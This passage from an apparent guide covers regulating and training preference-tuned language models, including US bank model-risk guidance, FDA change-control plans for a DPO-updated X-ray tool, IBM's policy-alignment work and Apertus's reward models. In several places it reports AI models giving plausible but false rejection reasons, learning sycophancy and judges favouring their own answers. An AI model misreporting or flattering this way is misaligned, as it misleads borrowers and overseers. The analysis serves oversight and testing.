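SR 26-2 is less demanding than its predecessor, SR 11-7. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it no longer calls for a review of each model at least once a year, annual approval of policies by the board or its delegates, or contingency plans for vendor models. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks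 with many complex models. They state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

### What the exclusion covers

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic AI takes actions, such as sending a payment, as well as producing text.) The bank's assistant is a generative model, so the guidance doesn't cover it. The guidance does cover the older scorecard that calculates an applicant's credit score, even when a loan officer sees both results on the same screen.

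The reward model is harder to classify because it produces a score instead of text. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A Bradley–Terry reward model arguably fits this definition, though the guidance does not address the case. A cautious bank would at least include the reward model in its model inventory, especially if the bank uses the scores to approve releases.

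When they issued the guidance, the agencies promised a request for information, a public call for comments that can precede new guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the planned request will cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. There is no sign that the agencies had published it by early December, so its questions are unknown. The CFPB page *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* is about a separate request from 2021.

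### What still binds the bank

The assistant is still subject to supervision despite the exclusion. According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. Another footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. If the bank let an untested assistant influence thousands of loans, examiners could object without relying on SR 26-2.

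Lending and consumer law also apply as before. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age, and entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. Because reviewers tend to prefer explanations that read well, preference training may teach the assistant to write plausible reasons rather than the actual ones. If the scorecard rejected an applicant because of high debt and the assistant's draft letter cites a short credit history, the letter is wrong even if it is clear and courteous. The bank should take the reasons from the system that made the decision and test whether the assistant preserves them. If the customer assistant falsely assures someone that missed payments will not affect a mortgage, that could also breach federal rules against deceptive practices.

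### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives examiners a more specific framework for examining banks' use of AI. Its title is the term the US government now uses for AI. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, and its examples of use include credit decisions and customer service.

The framework ranks uses by the harm a failure could cause, the system's authority to act, and the degree of human oversight. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the loan officers' assistant deserves strict controls because it influences credit decisions, even though it cannot approve a loan.

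Several of the 16 components apply directly to a preference pipeline. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), data governance may extend to feedback, logs and synthetic data, which would include preference pairs and model-written candidate answers. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may also document what the system is for, what it must not do and which data it can use. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An assistant that gives good answers 99.9% of the time could therefore raise questions if the remaining answers include invented reasons for rejecting applicants.

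The OCC's framework is optional for banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework is also not a nationwide standard. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

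### Room to adapt, or a gap to fill

The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 as making room for responsible innovation. Good technical reasons support that view. A bank can check a default prediction against the later outcome, but a courteous refusal to predict a credit decision has no such outcome. A yearly review would also be of little use for an assistant that the bank retrains every month. A second column in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, suggests that the agencies excluded these systems because the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework.

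The first American Banker column accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed them without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative systems and who challenges the results, and each bank has to work out its own answers. Questions about AI were already part of routine examinations by June, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

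It is less certain how hard examiners will press a bank that answers badly. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more confident about the tools examiners already have.

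The bank would be wise to plan as though there were a gap. The November framework helps it anticipate questions, but following it gives the bank no legal protection. If the assistant misleads borrowers, the bank will have to defend controls it chose itself. Much of SR 26-2 is still useful as a voluntary template. For instance, someone outside the tuning team could review a sample of preference pairs and have the power to stop a release. The bank could also compare the assistant's repayment assessments with what borrowers later did, and use red teaming to test behaviour that has no measurable outcome.

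### The FDA's plan for future updates

A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission each time it wants to modify an authorised device significantly, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. That would be slow and expensive for software that its maker retrains every few months. The manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. The EU AI Act's allowance for planned changes is similar, except that the bank in the previous section assesses its own plan.

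The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan contain a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device built on a generative model, so this example is hypothetical. A company sells software that drafts findings from chest X-rays, and a radiologist corrects and signs each draft. Each correction yields a preference pair, with the radiologist's text as the chosen answer and the software's draft as the rejected one. The company wants to run DPO on the new pairs every quarter.

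*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA wants the description of modifications to cover a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify, and to specify whether the manufacturer will release them manually or automatically. The company could limit its description to quarterly DPO to reduce missed mentions of five named conditions, including collapsed lung. It would keep the base model, the type of X-ray and the intended users fixed, and release each update manually to all hospitals.

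The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each update. A workable protocol for this software would cover:

- **Data:** which hospitals supply the pairs, who may correct drafts, and how the company keeps test patients out of training
- **Training:** the DPO loss, the permitted range of β, the reference model and the rule for stopping
- **Testing:** X-rays with independently confirmed findings, and limits for missed and invented conditions set in advance
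- **Release:** who approves the update, how hospitals learn about it, and how to restore the previous version

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks. One risk comes from the company's preference pairs. Radiologists write every chosen answer and the software writes every rejected one, so DPO can pick up any consistent difference between them, much as it did in the sycophancy study by Blank and colleagues. If busy radiologists delete remarks about normal findings, the software may learn to write less about everything, including small abnormalities. The company should therefore test for conditions outside the five on its list.

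### Why repeated updates can add up

A plan can limit every individual update and still permit a large change over time. In DPO's ideal solution, one round multiplies the probabilities of the reference model $\pi_0$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. Suppose the company uses each new model as the reference for the next round, and the radiologists' preferences stay the same. After $n$ rounds the result is

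$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the same as a single round with $\beta/n$. Four quarterly rounds at β = 0.2 therefore move the model as far as one round at β = 0.05. If the rewards of two descriptions differ by 0.2, the first round multiplies the odds of the better one by about 2.7 ($e^1$), and four rounds multiply them by about 55 ($e^4$).

If the company keeps the originally authorised model as the reference in every round, the factor stays at 2.7, so the plan should name the reference model as well as the range of β. The company still has to measure the change, because real training does not reach the ideal solution exactly.

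The pass mark for each update should be set against the authorised version, so that small losses don't accumulate. If each quarterly update could pass with a detection rate for collapsed lungs up to one percentage point below the previous version's, the rate could fall by eight points over eight quarters without the software failing a test.

Some updates would not fit the plan at all:

| Proposed update | Covered by this plan? | Reason |
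|---|---|---|
| Quarterly DPO within the stated limits | Yes, if it passes the tests | The plan describes both the change and its tests |
| Retraining to "improve answers" as feedback arrives | No | The aim is too vague to verify |
| An LLM judge in place of radiologists | No | The protocol relies on corrections by radiologists |
| A new base model | No | The plan keeps the base model fixed |
| Drafting findings from CT scans | No | The input is different and needs different tests |
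| Recommending treatment | No | The software would have a new intended use |

The company could have included some of these, such as the LLM judge, by describing and justifying them in the original plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, a change outside it falls under the ordinary rules, and a significant change generally needs a new submission. If a quarterly update misses its pass mark, the company has to keep the previous version in service while it looks for the cause. It cannot lower the pass mark and release the update under the same plan.

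## Turning written rules into preference pairs: IBM's Alignment Studio and a recruitment assistant

So far, the bank's own staff have judged its preference pairs. This is slow for a long rulebook, and several research groups have had language models write the training examples from the rules instead. A group at IBM described an early system of this kind in 2024, and researchers in Milan applied a similar idea to hiring in 2025. Generating the examples has since become easy, but it is much harder to tell whether a model trained on them has learned the rules.

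### From a code of conduct to a chatbot

*Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a chatbot for IBM employees. The chatbot answers general questions, but its advice must follow IBM's *Business Conduct Guidelines*, which then had 46 pages and about 11,500 words. The researchers counted 306 separate enforceable policies in the guidelines.

Training a model on the raw text would teach it the code's vocabulary but not how to apply a policy to a situation. The system's first component, Framers, therefore turns the document into two kinds of example. Instruction examples give the model a task, such as answering a question about a policy. The researchers extracted a small set from the code and had other language models expand it to 100,000. After removing malformed examples and setting some aside for testing, they had about 76,000 left for training.

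Scenario examples describe a situation that complies with a policy, violates it, or can't be judged without more information. In one, a friend asks Asha, an employee, about a confidential deal, and she politely declines. Answering would have violated the policy, and the two versions of the scenario come close to a preference pair.

Some policies depend on facts they don't state. A model can't apply a ban on working for competitors without information about who the competitors are. Framers supplies these facts with an ontology, a structured map of organisations, people and their relationships, built partly from the public database Wikidata. The ontology can also be used to check the training data's coverage, because each of its terms should appear there at least once.

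The second component, Instructors, trains the model. It can use SFT, or reinforcement learning with reward models for different values and weights to settle conflicts between them. The third, Auditors, tests the result on a small curated set and then by red teaming. Testers give the same prompt to the aligned model and to one that has never seen the policy data, which leads to one of four results:

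| Aligned model | Unaligned model | What the testers conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy | Follows the policy | The prompt was too easy to need the training |
| Follows the policy | Breaks the policy | The training was needed |
| Gives the worse answer | Gives the better answer | Conflicting values or poor data may have done harm |
| Breaks the policy | Breaks the policy | The model needs more or better data |

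The comparison is worth copying. A bare pass rate would credit the training with everything the model could already do.

IBM's demonstration was simpler than the design. It applied SFT to one of the company's Granite models and gave both the aligned and unaligned versions retrieval, which finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In one test question, an employee whose brother runs a start-up asked what insider information about IBM's new venture fund they could send him. The unaligned model's response defined inside information but did not answer the question. The aligned model's response was "None," with an explanation. The paper gives a few such examples but no scores, so it shows that the design can be built but not how well it works.

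### What DPO added

Six of the same researchers tried DPO later that year. In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, Padhi, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) split the code into 78 passages and had a larger model write questions about each one. Every question came with one answer faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. This produced 164,000 pairs, or about 14 for every word of the code. They trained the open model Mistral 7B with SFT and then with DPO, using a β of 0.1.

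An LLM judge compared the models' answers. Averaged over all opponents, the SFT model won 60.3% of comparisons and the DPO model 61.5%, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. In direct comparisons between the two, DPO won either 54% or 50%, depending on which answer the judge saw first. On a second document, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the SFT model was slightly ahead. DPO added very little, possibly because its learning rate was a hundred times lower than SFT's, so the training barely changed the model. The test questions also came from the same generator as the training data, so even a high score would be weak evidence that the model had learned the code.

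An answer written to contradict a policy also tends to be easy to spot. *SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for subtler failures. One model writes questions designed to provoke a violation, a second is meant to answer within the rules, and a judge checks the answer. If the answer breaks a rule, it becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair. The model being trained then writes the chosen answer with the rules in its context.

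With only 277 to 720 pairs for each set of 8 to 13 rules, average compliance rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B, again as scored by an LLM judge. Each pair cost about four cents to generate. At 50 pairs per policy, IBM's 306 policies would need 15,300 pairs, which would cost less than $600. If a person spent two minutes checking each pair, the review would take 510 hours.

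### A recruitment assistant trained on regulations or legends

In *Tuning LLM-Based Advisors for the Common Good*, Mauri, Sargsyan and Damiani (2025) propose taking preferences from regulation because they distrust human reviewers. In their example, a recruiter wants a model to rank experts in collecting digital evidence. Two possible answers rank the same man first, with a score of 100. Answer A ranks another man second with 90. Answer B ranks a woman second with 94, described in the answer as a base score of 70 plus a 20% diversity bonus. Mauri and colleagues worry that a recruiter focused on short-term productivity will prefer A, even after instructions to consider diversity, and that adding more reviewers may not help.

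The example shows how much checking a pair needs. A 20% bonus on 70 gives 84, or 90 if it means 20 points, but not 94. The answer also infers the woman's gender, and a bonus based on a guess about gender could itself be discriminatory. A regulation that calls for gender parity doesn't settle whether to give a bonus or how large it should be. Somebody has to interpret the regulation, and their judgement enters the data much as a reviewer's would.

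The study compares training data drawn from the text of regulations and official recommendations with data drawn from "legends", success stories about compliance that a language model invented. In one, a logistics company adopts EU-compliant hiring practices and improves staff retention and reputation scores by 20%. The authors expect such stories to help a model apply abstract principles to new cases. The stories could also teach it that rules matter because following them benefits the company, or lead it to cite the invented 20% as a fact. The paper doesn't report the number of pairs, the DPO settings or how the rejected answers were made, so another team could not reproduce either dataset.

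The models were tested on eight tasks from GLUE, a general language benchmark, rewritten around EU rules on gender parity. A grammar task became a test for gender stereotypes, and tasks on whether one sentence follows from another became tests of whether a scenario complies with the rules. The two tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini had average accuracies between 0.891 and 0.926. The version trained on regulations did better on the compliance tasks, while the one trained on legends did better at judging whether two texts express the same principle.

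Both tuned models beat the untuned one on several tasks, but the untuned model's scores appear only in a chart. Several tasks produced perfect scores, which suggests that they were too easy. None of the eight tasks involves ranking candidates, the job in the example. The authors call the results preliminary and say the benchmark is not a substitute for evaluating compliance.

They also conclude that DPO suits written standards better than RLHF, which reflects the views of individual raters. This conclusion confuses the training method with the source of the preferences. The DPO loss is the same whether the winning answer was chosen by a recruiter or on the basis of a regulation, and a reward model could learn from regulation-based pairs too. A fair test would use both methods on the same pairs. Wang and colleagues did this with two reinforcement-learning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and their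 mix of SFT and DPO produced higher compliance.

### One pair, from clause to record

Under clause 2.3 of IBM's code, for example, employees may share confidential information with another party only if their manager has approved, both parties have signed a suitable agreement, and IBM's lawyers have approved that agreement.

Each prompt should test only one of these conditions. For example, an employee might write, "A supplier wants our unannounced product plans before tomorrow's meeting. My manager has approved it, but we haven't signed a confidentiality agreement yet. Can I send the plans today?"

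The chosen answer could be, "Not yet. Your manager's approval isn't enough. IBM and the supplier must first sign an agreement that IBM Counsel has approved. If the meeting can't move, I suggest contacting Counsel today."

The rejected answer could read, "Yes, because your manager has approved it. Mark the plans as confidential, send them only to the people attending, and have the agreement signed at the meeting." This sounds careful and mentions the agreement, but the agreement should be signed before the plans are sent. An obviously wrong answer, such as telling the employee to post the plans online, would teach the model very little.

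The three conditions can be combined in eight ways, and only one combination permits sharing. If the pairs covered all eight equally, a model that always refused would be right seven times out of eight. The permitted case should therefore make up about half of the pairs. One of those pairs should have the same supplier and deadline but a signed and approved agreement.

To trace the pair back to its clause, the company needs a record such as this:

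| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | 2.3, with the exact sentence and its hash |
| Document | Hash of the file and the date of download |
| Facts in the prompt | Manager's approval: yes; signed agreement: no |
| Correct result | Sharing not allowed |
| Exceptions considered | 1.6, contact with government agencies: not relevant |
| Origin of each answer | Model, version and the instruction it received |
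| Reviewer | Name, date and reason for the choice |
| Related pairs | Versions that change one fact |
| Use | Training or testing |

If the chatbot later approves a forbidden disclosure, an auditor can use these records to find every pair on clause 2.3 and check whether the pairs were right. The records can't show which pair, if any, caused the mistake.

### Rules that need judgement and rules that conflict

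Clause 2.3 works well because it breaks down into yes-or-no conditions, but Clause 5.3 is harder. It requires employees to weigh the facts impartially when choosing a supplier, and to avoid even the appearance of seeking special treatment for one. Two experienced compliance officers could disagree about whether an enthusiastic email gives that appearance. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's models made different but defensible choices where a principle needed interpretation.

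Achintalwar and colleagues offer a partial remedy in their third type of scenario, where the right response is that more information is needed. IBM's code includes similar advice: "don't guess. Ask for help." This works when a fact is missing, but not when everyone knows the facts and disagrees about what is impartial. In *Standardizing Intelligence*, Imperial, Jones and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) consider the objection that such compliance is superficial because models struggle with unusual cases. They reply that AI should be a first-line assistant for routine work, overseen by experts. That is reasonable, but the model must then recognise unusual cases, so some of the preference pairs should reward it for handing a case over.

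Conflicting rules can do more damage. Suppose an employee wants to give a regulator confidential files about suspected fraud. Clause 2.3, read alone, requires a manager's approval and a signed agreement. But under clause 1.6, nothing in the code stops employees from contacting a government agency without IBM's consent, as far as the law permits. A model trained on hundreds of pairs about clause 2.3 and only a handful about clause 1.6 might tell the employee to get a manager's approval first.

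Wang and colleagues settle conflicts with a fixed order that ranks rules first by the stage of the conversation they govern, then puts prohibitions above positive rules. If both clauses belonged to the same stage, this order would probably favour clause 2.3 and give the wrong answer. OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the version that *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes, each section has an authority level, and the higher level takes precedence. For a company code, lawyers should decide which clause prevails, and reviewers should record the decision with the preference pair. The weights in Alignment Studio are better suited to trade-offs, such as brevity against detail, than to a legal exception that must always apply.

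### Rules that change after training

One copy of IBM's *Business Conduct Guidelines* tells employees who suspect a data breach to call the IBM Help Desk. A second, apparently newer copy tells them to report it to the Cybersecurity Incident Response Team. Both copies number the clause 2.5, so a record with only the clause number would still look correct. A hash of the clause's text would reveal the change, and the company could quickly list every preference pair that needs replacing.

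Correcting the model takes more work, because deleting a pair doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The company has to retrain from an earlier version, or train on new pairs and then check that the model no longer gives the old advice.

Putting the new rule in the prompt may not be enough either. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on policies until a short identifier could replace the policy text. When given a replacement policy, the trained versions of Qwen3-32B completed 5% to 8% of the tasks, compared with 53% for the original model working from a policy in its prompt. The study used artificial policies and trained with SFT and further pretraining instead of DPO, so the loss could be smaller in a DPO pipeline. The effect is still large enough that a company should test for it.

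Mauri and colleagues consider regulation-based tuning well suited to rapidly evolving fields, but they did not test what happens when a rule changes. Wang and colleagues can generate new pairs quickly and cheaply, which would help when rules change, but they trained a separate model for each set of rules and never replaced one set with another. Imperial and colleagues are more cautious and think fine-tuning may be effective only for standards that will stay the same for a long time.

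### Pairs that teach the wording

If most chosen answers mention IBM Counsel and few rejected ones do, a model can lower its DPO loss by mentioning IBM Counsel more often. An example from Padhi and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish this kind of learned wording from understanding. Asked about a colleague who reports incomplete hours, the DPO model adds a warning about penalties and a closing line on asking for help, both copied nearly word for word from clause 4.2. The answer is faithful to the code, but it doesn't show that the model could apply the clause to a case the code doesn't describe.

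Liu and colleagues have stronger evidence. As they increased the SFT data from 1,000 to 30,000 examples, success on the trained tasks rose from 16% to 47%, but the score on questions about the policy itself fell from 59 to 13 out of 100. They conclude that SFT tends to "hard-code task solutions".

In *SpecAlign*, the chosen and rejected answers are similar in wording, which makes this shortcut harder. But the model in training generates the chosen answers and a model from the GLM family generates the rejected ones, so the pairs carry a similar risk to those in the sycophancy study by Blank and colleagues. The best check is to change one fact in a test prompt and keep the rest. A model that has only learned to output "contact Counsel" will do so even when the agreement is already signed and approved.

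### Putting the rule in the prompt or in a filter

A company could skip the training and put the code of conduct in the prompt. It could then change a rule in minutes, and its logs would record exactly what text the model had for each answer. At 11,500 words, IBM's code fits easily in a modern prompt. Cost is a stronger objection for larger rulebooks. Liu and colleagues report commercial policies of about 50,000 tokens, and their training shortened prompts by up to 97.3%.

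*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that giving an AI agent its policies in the prompt did not reliably prevent violations. Adding a guard, a separate model trained to check each action, cut the attack success rate by a further 40% to 44% in relative terms and blocked fewer legitimate requests. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) proposes a filter for a human resources assistant, in which a small model checks inputs and outputs against rules taken from policy documents.

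Software can enforce some rules without a language model. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into fixed checks on an agent's actions. Under clause 2.3, such a check could block an email to the supplier unless the contract database held a signed agreement, however persuasive the employee was. The check could not correct a chatbot that wrongly told the employee to send the plans from a personal phone, because *NOMOS* does not cover rules about what a model may say.

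For its code, IBM could sensibly enforce hard conditions with checks, look up contact details and other facts that may change at run time, and use preference pairs for stable rules about what to advise and when to refer a case to a person. The company would have to test these parts together. When Padhi and colleagues added retrieval to their DPO model, its average win rate fell from 61.5% to 39.0%, and performance dropped even when the retrieved passage was the right one. They suspect that what the model had learned conflicted with the retrieved text.

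## Reward models and a written charter: Apertus

IBM's researchers started from their own company's code of conduct, but a company that downloads an open-weight model starts from somebody else's rules and usually can't find out what they were. Apertus is an exception because its developers publish the data, the code and the principles behind it as well as the model. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) built it with the EU's transparency duties in mind. The first version appeared in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, with a different alignment method.

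### Ordinary prompts and contested ones

People broadly agree on what makes a good answer to most prompts. A loan calculation, for example, is right or wrong whatever the reader's politics. But politics affects what readers consider a good answer to a question about rent caps, and the Apertus team didn't want to rely on a general-purpose reward model for such questions.

*Apertus* (2025), the first technical report, describes how the team used the language model Qwen3-32B to separate controversial prompts from ordinary ones. After adding two collections of toxic and controversial conversations, the team had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones. The sorting was rough, with 73% accuracy against 800 labels from volunteers, and any two volunteers agreed only 66% of the time.

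Five models from the Llama and Qwen families generated candidate answers, and the SFT version of Apertus generated ten more per prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained reward model, scored the answers to ordinary prompts. Its developers trained it on 26 million preference pairs prepared jointly by people and AI systems.

For contested prompts, Qwen3-32B acted as an LLM judge. It received the Swiss AI Charter, the question and one answer, and had to reply with a number from 1 to 9. The team took the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, if the judge gave 50% to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 6, the score would be 7.1. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs.

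In the slides *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026), Apertus's co-lead describes the model's behaviour as trained "without direct human feedback". Human preferences did enter indirectly, through the reward model's 26 million pairs. The slides also mention a diverse set of models judging by the charter, while the technical report names only Qwen3-32B as a charter judge. If a supervisor asked the bank who had decided that one answer was better than another, the bank would have to give a model's name and the text of its instructions.

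### The charter and its survey

The charter has 11 articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses, and takes up a little over two pages. The team based it on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism. Article 10 requires humans to keep ultimate control of decisions. Article 6 is the most relevant to a bank, because it says the model should educate people without giving licensed professional advice.

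The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, of whom about 88% passed an attention check. Respondents said how far chatbots should follow each article. With neutral answers excluded, agreement ranged from 92.6% for Article 6 to 99.4% for the first two articles, which cover response quality and sound reasoning. The report gives an average of 97.3%, although its 11 rates average 96.4%.

Respondents were likely to agree with the articles, because few people would object to verified facts or courtesy. In a second, more revealing task, they ranked the articles by importance, putting sound reasoning, preventing harm and human agency near the top and resolving value conflicts near the bottom. The judge's instructions contain the whole charter but not this ranking.

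The respondents never saw the judge's scores. To test the scores, the team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, then checked whether the scores fell in the same order. This shows that a judge can detect when a language model has made an answer worse, but not that it applies Article 6 as a compliance officer would. The judge also had to reply "with only the number", so there is no record of which clause an answer broke.

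The split between prompts may cause a bigger problem for regulated users. A customer's question about fixing a mortgage rate looks technical, so it would probably have gone to the Skywork reward model, which did not use the charter. Article 6 would then have had no effect on the answer's score, even though banks worry about this kind of answer.

### How QRPO turns scores into targets

Apertus 1.0 learned from these scores through quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), introduced in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025). QRPO starts from the same equation as DPO, where the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. DPO compares two answers so that the sum $Z$ cancels, while QRPO changes the reward so that $Z$ has a known value.

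It does this by replacing each score with a rank. The reference model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the quantile reward $R_q(x,y)$ is the share of them that score no higher than answer $y$. If the reference model wrote a very large number of answers, their ranks would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sum then becomes a simple integral:

$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

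The loss for one answer is the squared gap between the two sides of the equation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}} = \left(R_q(x,y) - \beta \log Z_q - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

It is zero when the log-ratio equals $R_q/\beta - \log Z_q$. Every answer therefore has its own target and needs no partner.

In the mortgage example, suppose the reference model writes ten answers. The careful answer outscores eight of them, so its $R_q$ is 0.8, and the reassuring one outscores two, so its $R_q$ is 0.2. With β = 0.5, $Z_q$ is 3.19 and its logarithm is 1.16. The target log-ratio for the careful answer is 0.8/0.5 − 1.16 = 0.44, so training aims to make it about 1.55 times as likely as before. The target for the reassuring answer is −0.76, or about 0.47 times as likely.

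QRPO avoids a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Under QRPO, the careful answer's loss is 0.048 before training and would rise to 0.517 if the answer's log-ratio fell to −1.

The method depends heavily on β. Apertus used β = 5 divided by the length of the answer, which averaged about 0.03. The targets are then very different:

| Reference answers outscored | Target probability at β = 0.5 | Target probability at β = 0.03 |
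|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2.3 times the original | 33 times |
| 9 of 10 | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 of 10 | 1.55 times | 0.04 times |
| 2 of 10 | 0.47 times | Practically zero |

At 0.03, training makes an answer less likely even if it outscores eight of the ten reference answers. A slight error in the reward model's score for a single reference answer can cause training to make an answer less likely instead of more likely. Real training stops far short of these targets but moves in the same direction. A bank that used QRPO would need to keep the scores of all ten reference answers so that a target could be recomputed.

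Researchers call this an absolute reward to distinguish it from a pairwise comparison, but it is still relative to what the reference model can write. If all ten reference answers promise the mortgage, an answer that makes the same promise more politely can get the highest rank.

### QRPO against DPO

The first *Apertus* report compares QRPO and DPO on the same data. For each prompt, the team picked one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. DPO used them as a pair, and QRPO used each separately. The methods did about equally well on the 8B model, but QRPO did better on the 70B model. Adjusting for answer length helped both methods.

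The team nevertheless returned to DPO for the second version, described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). That report includes an indirect comparison of QRPO and DPO. On 16 tests, the released Apertus 1.0 8B, trained with QRPO, averaged 3.1 points more than the SFT model it came from. Starting from the same SFT model, the best standard DPO run gained 4.1 points and the best length-adjusted run gained 5.5.

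These figures don't prove that DPO is the better method, because the new runs used different prompts and answers and were the best of many. Standard DPO's lead also depends on a single test, AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge rates chat answers. Without that test, the QRPO model would be ahead of the standard DPO model by about 0.6 points, but the length-adjusted DPO model would still lead.

### What the charter added in version 1.5

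For the new preference pairs, 24 models with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters answered every prompt. A judge model, Qwen3-235B, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. This produced 245,898 pairs.

The team trained only the 70B model on these fixed pairs. It then trained both models with online DPO, in which the model being trained writes new answers to each prompt and a judge picks the best and worst. For speed, the team used a smaller judge at this stage, Qwen3.6-27B, and scored only helpfulness.

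The team applied the charter last, and only to the 8B model. This stage used self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) and took two hours. The model answers a prompt, and the judge reads the answer and the charter and writes advice on how to improve the answer. The team adds that advice to the prompt and measures how the model's probabilities for its own answer change. Training then teaches the model to produce the changed probabilities without the advice. If it is saved, written advice is a better audit record than a score alone.

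Xu and colleagues scored how closely the models followed the charter after each training stage. The 8B model rose from 34.3% to 56.8% during DPO, in which the judges were not given the charter, and then to 66.7% during the charter stage. The 70B model reached 72.2% without a charter stage. Much of the score probably reflects general answer quality, since several of the charter's articles ask for clear, accurate and courteous answers. A company that trains on its own charter should make the same stage-by-stage comparison before attributing the result to the charter.

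The 70B model missed its charter stage because of a configuration error. The team left the stage out because trial runs of it had made the model worse at mathematics. They found only after the release that the DPO and SDPO runs had used inconsistent settings for the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. With the settings corrected, training was stable and the charter score rose by a modest 2.4%. A bank's training log should therefore include tokenizer settings, which are easy to overlook beside β and the learning rate.

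### Checking a borrowed reward model

A bank could download the Skywork reward model or one of the Qwen judges and use it to select its own preference pairs. The preferences in that scorer's training data would then influence the selection, so the bank would need to find out where they came from. Skywork's training data contains 26 million pairs, and the bank needs to know how many concerned lending, in which languages and under which country's law. It should ask the same about the pairs published with Apertus 1.5. Their 23 sources cover mathematics, code, science, safety and general chat, and none is specifically about finance or law.

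The bank should also check which models wrote the answers. Qwen3-235B was both the judge and one of the 24 models judged, and it wrote 21.6% of the chosen answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers. When their figures for each model are added up, Qwen models account for about 76% of the chosen answers and 14% of the rejected ones. Three small models from other families wrote 73% of the rejected answers. Some of this reflects real differences in quality. But the models in the study by Blank and colleagues learned to give in to users through this kind of consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, and training on the best and worst of 24 answers makes the difference stronger.

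A high place on a public leaderboard, which Skywork had in the summer of 2025, is weak evidence of accuracy in the bank's own field. The bank can measure that accuracy by having its staff judge 400 of its own pairs and counting how often the scorer agrees with them. If it agrees on 300, the rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. That would be a good result if two trained officers agree with each other 77% of the time, but a poor one if they agree 95% of the time.

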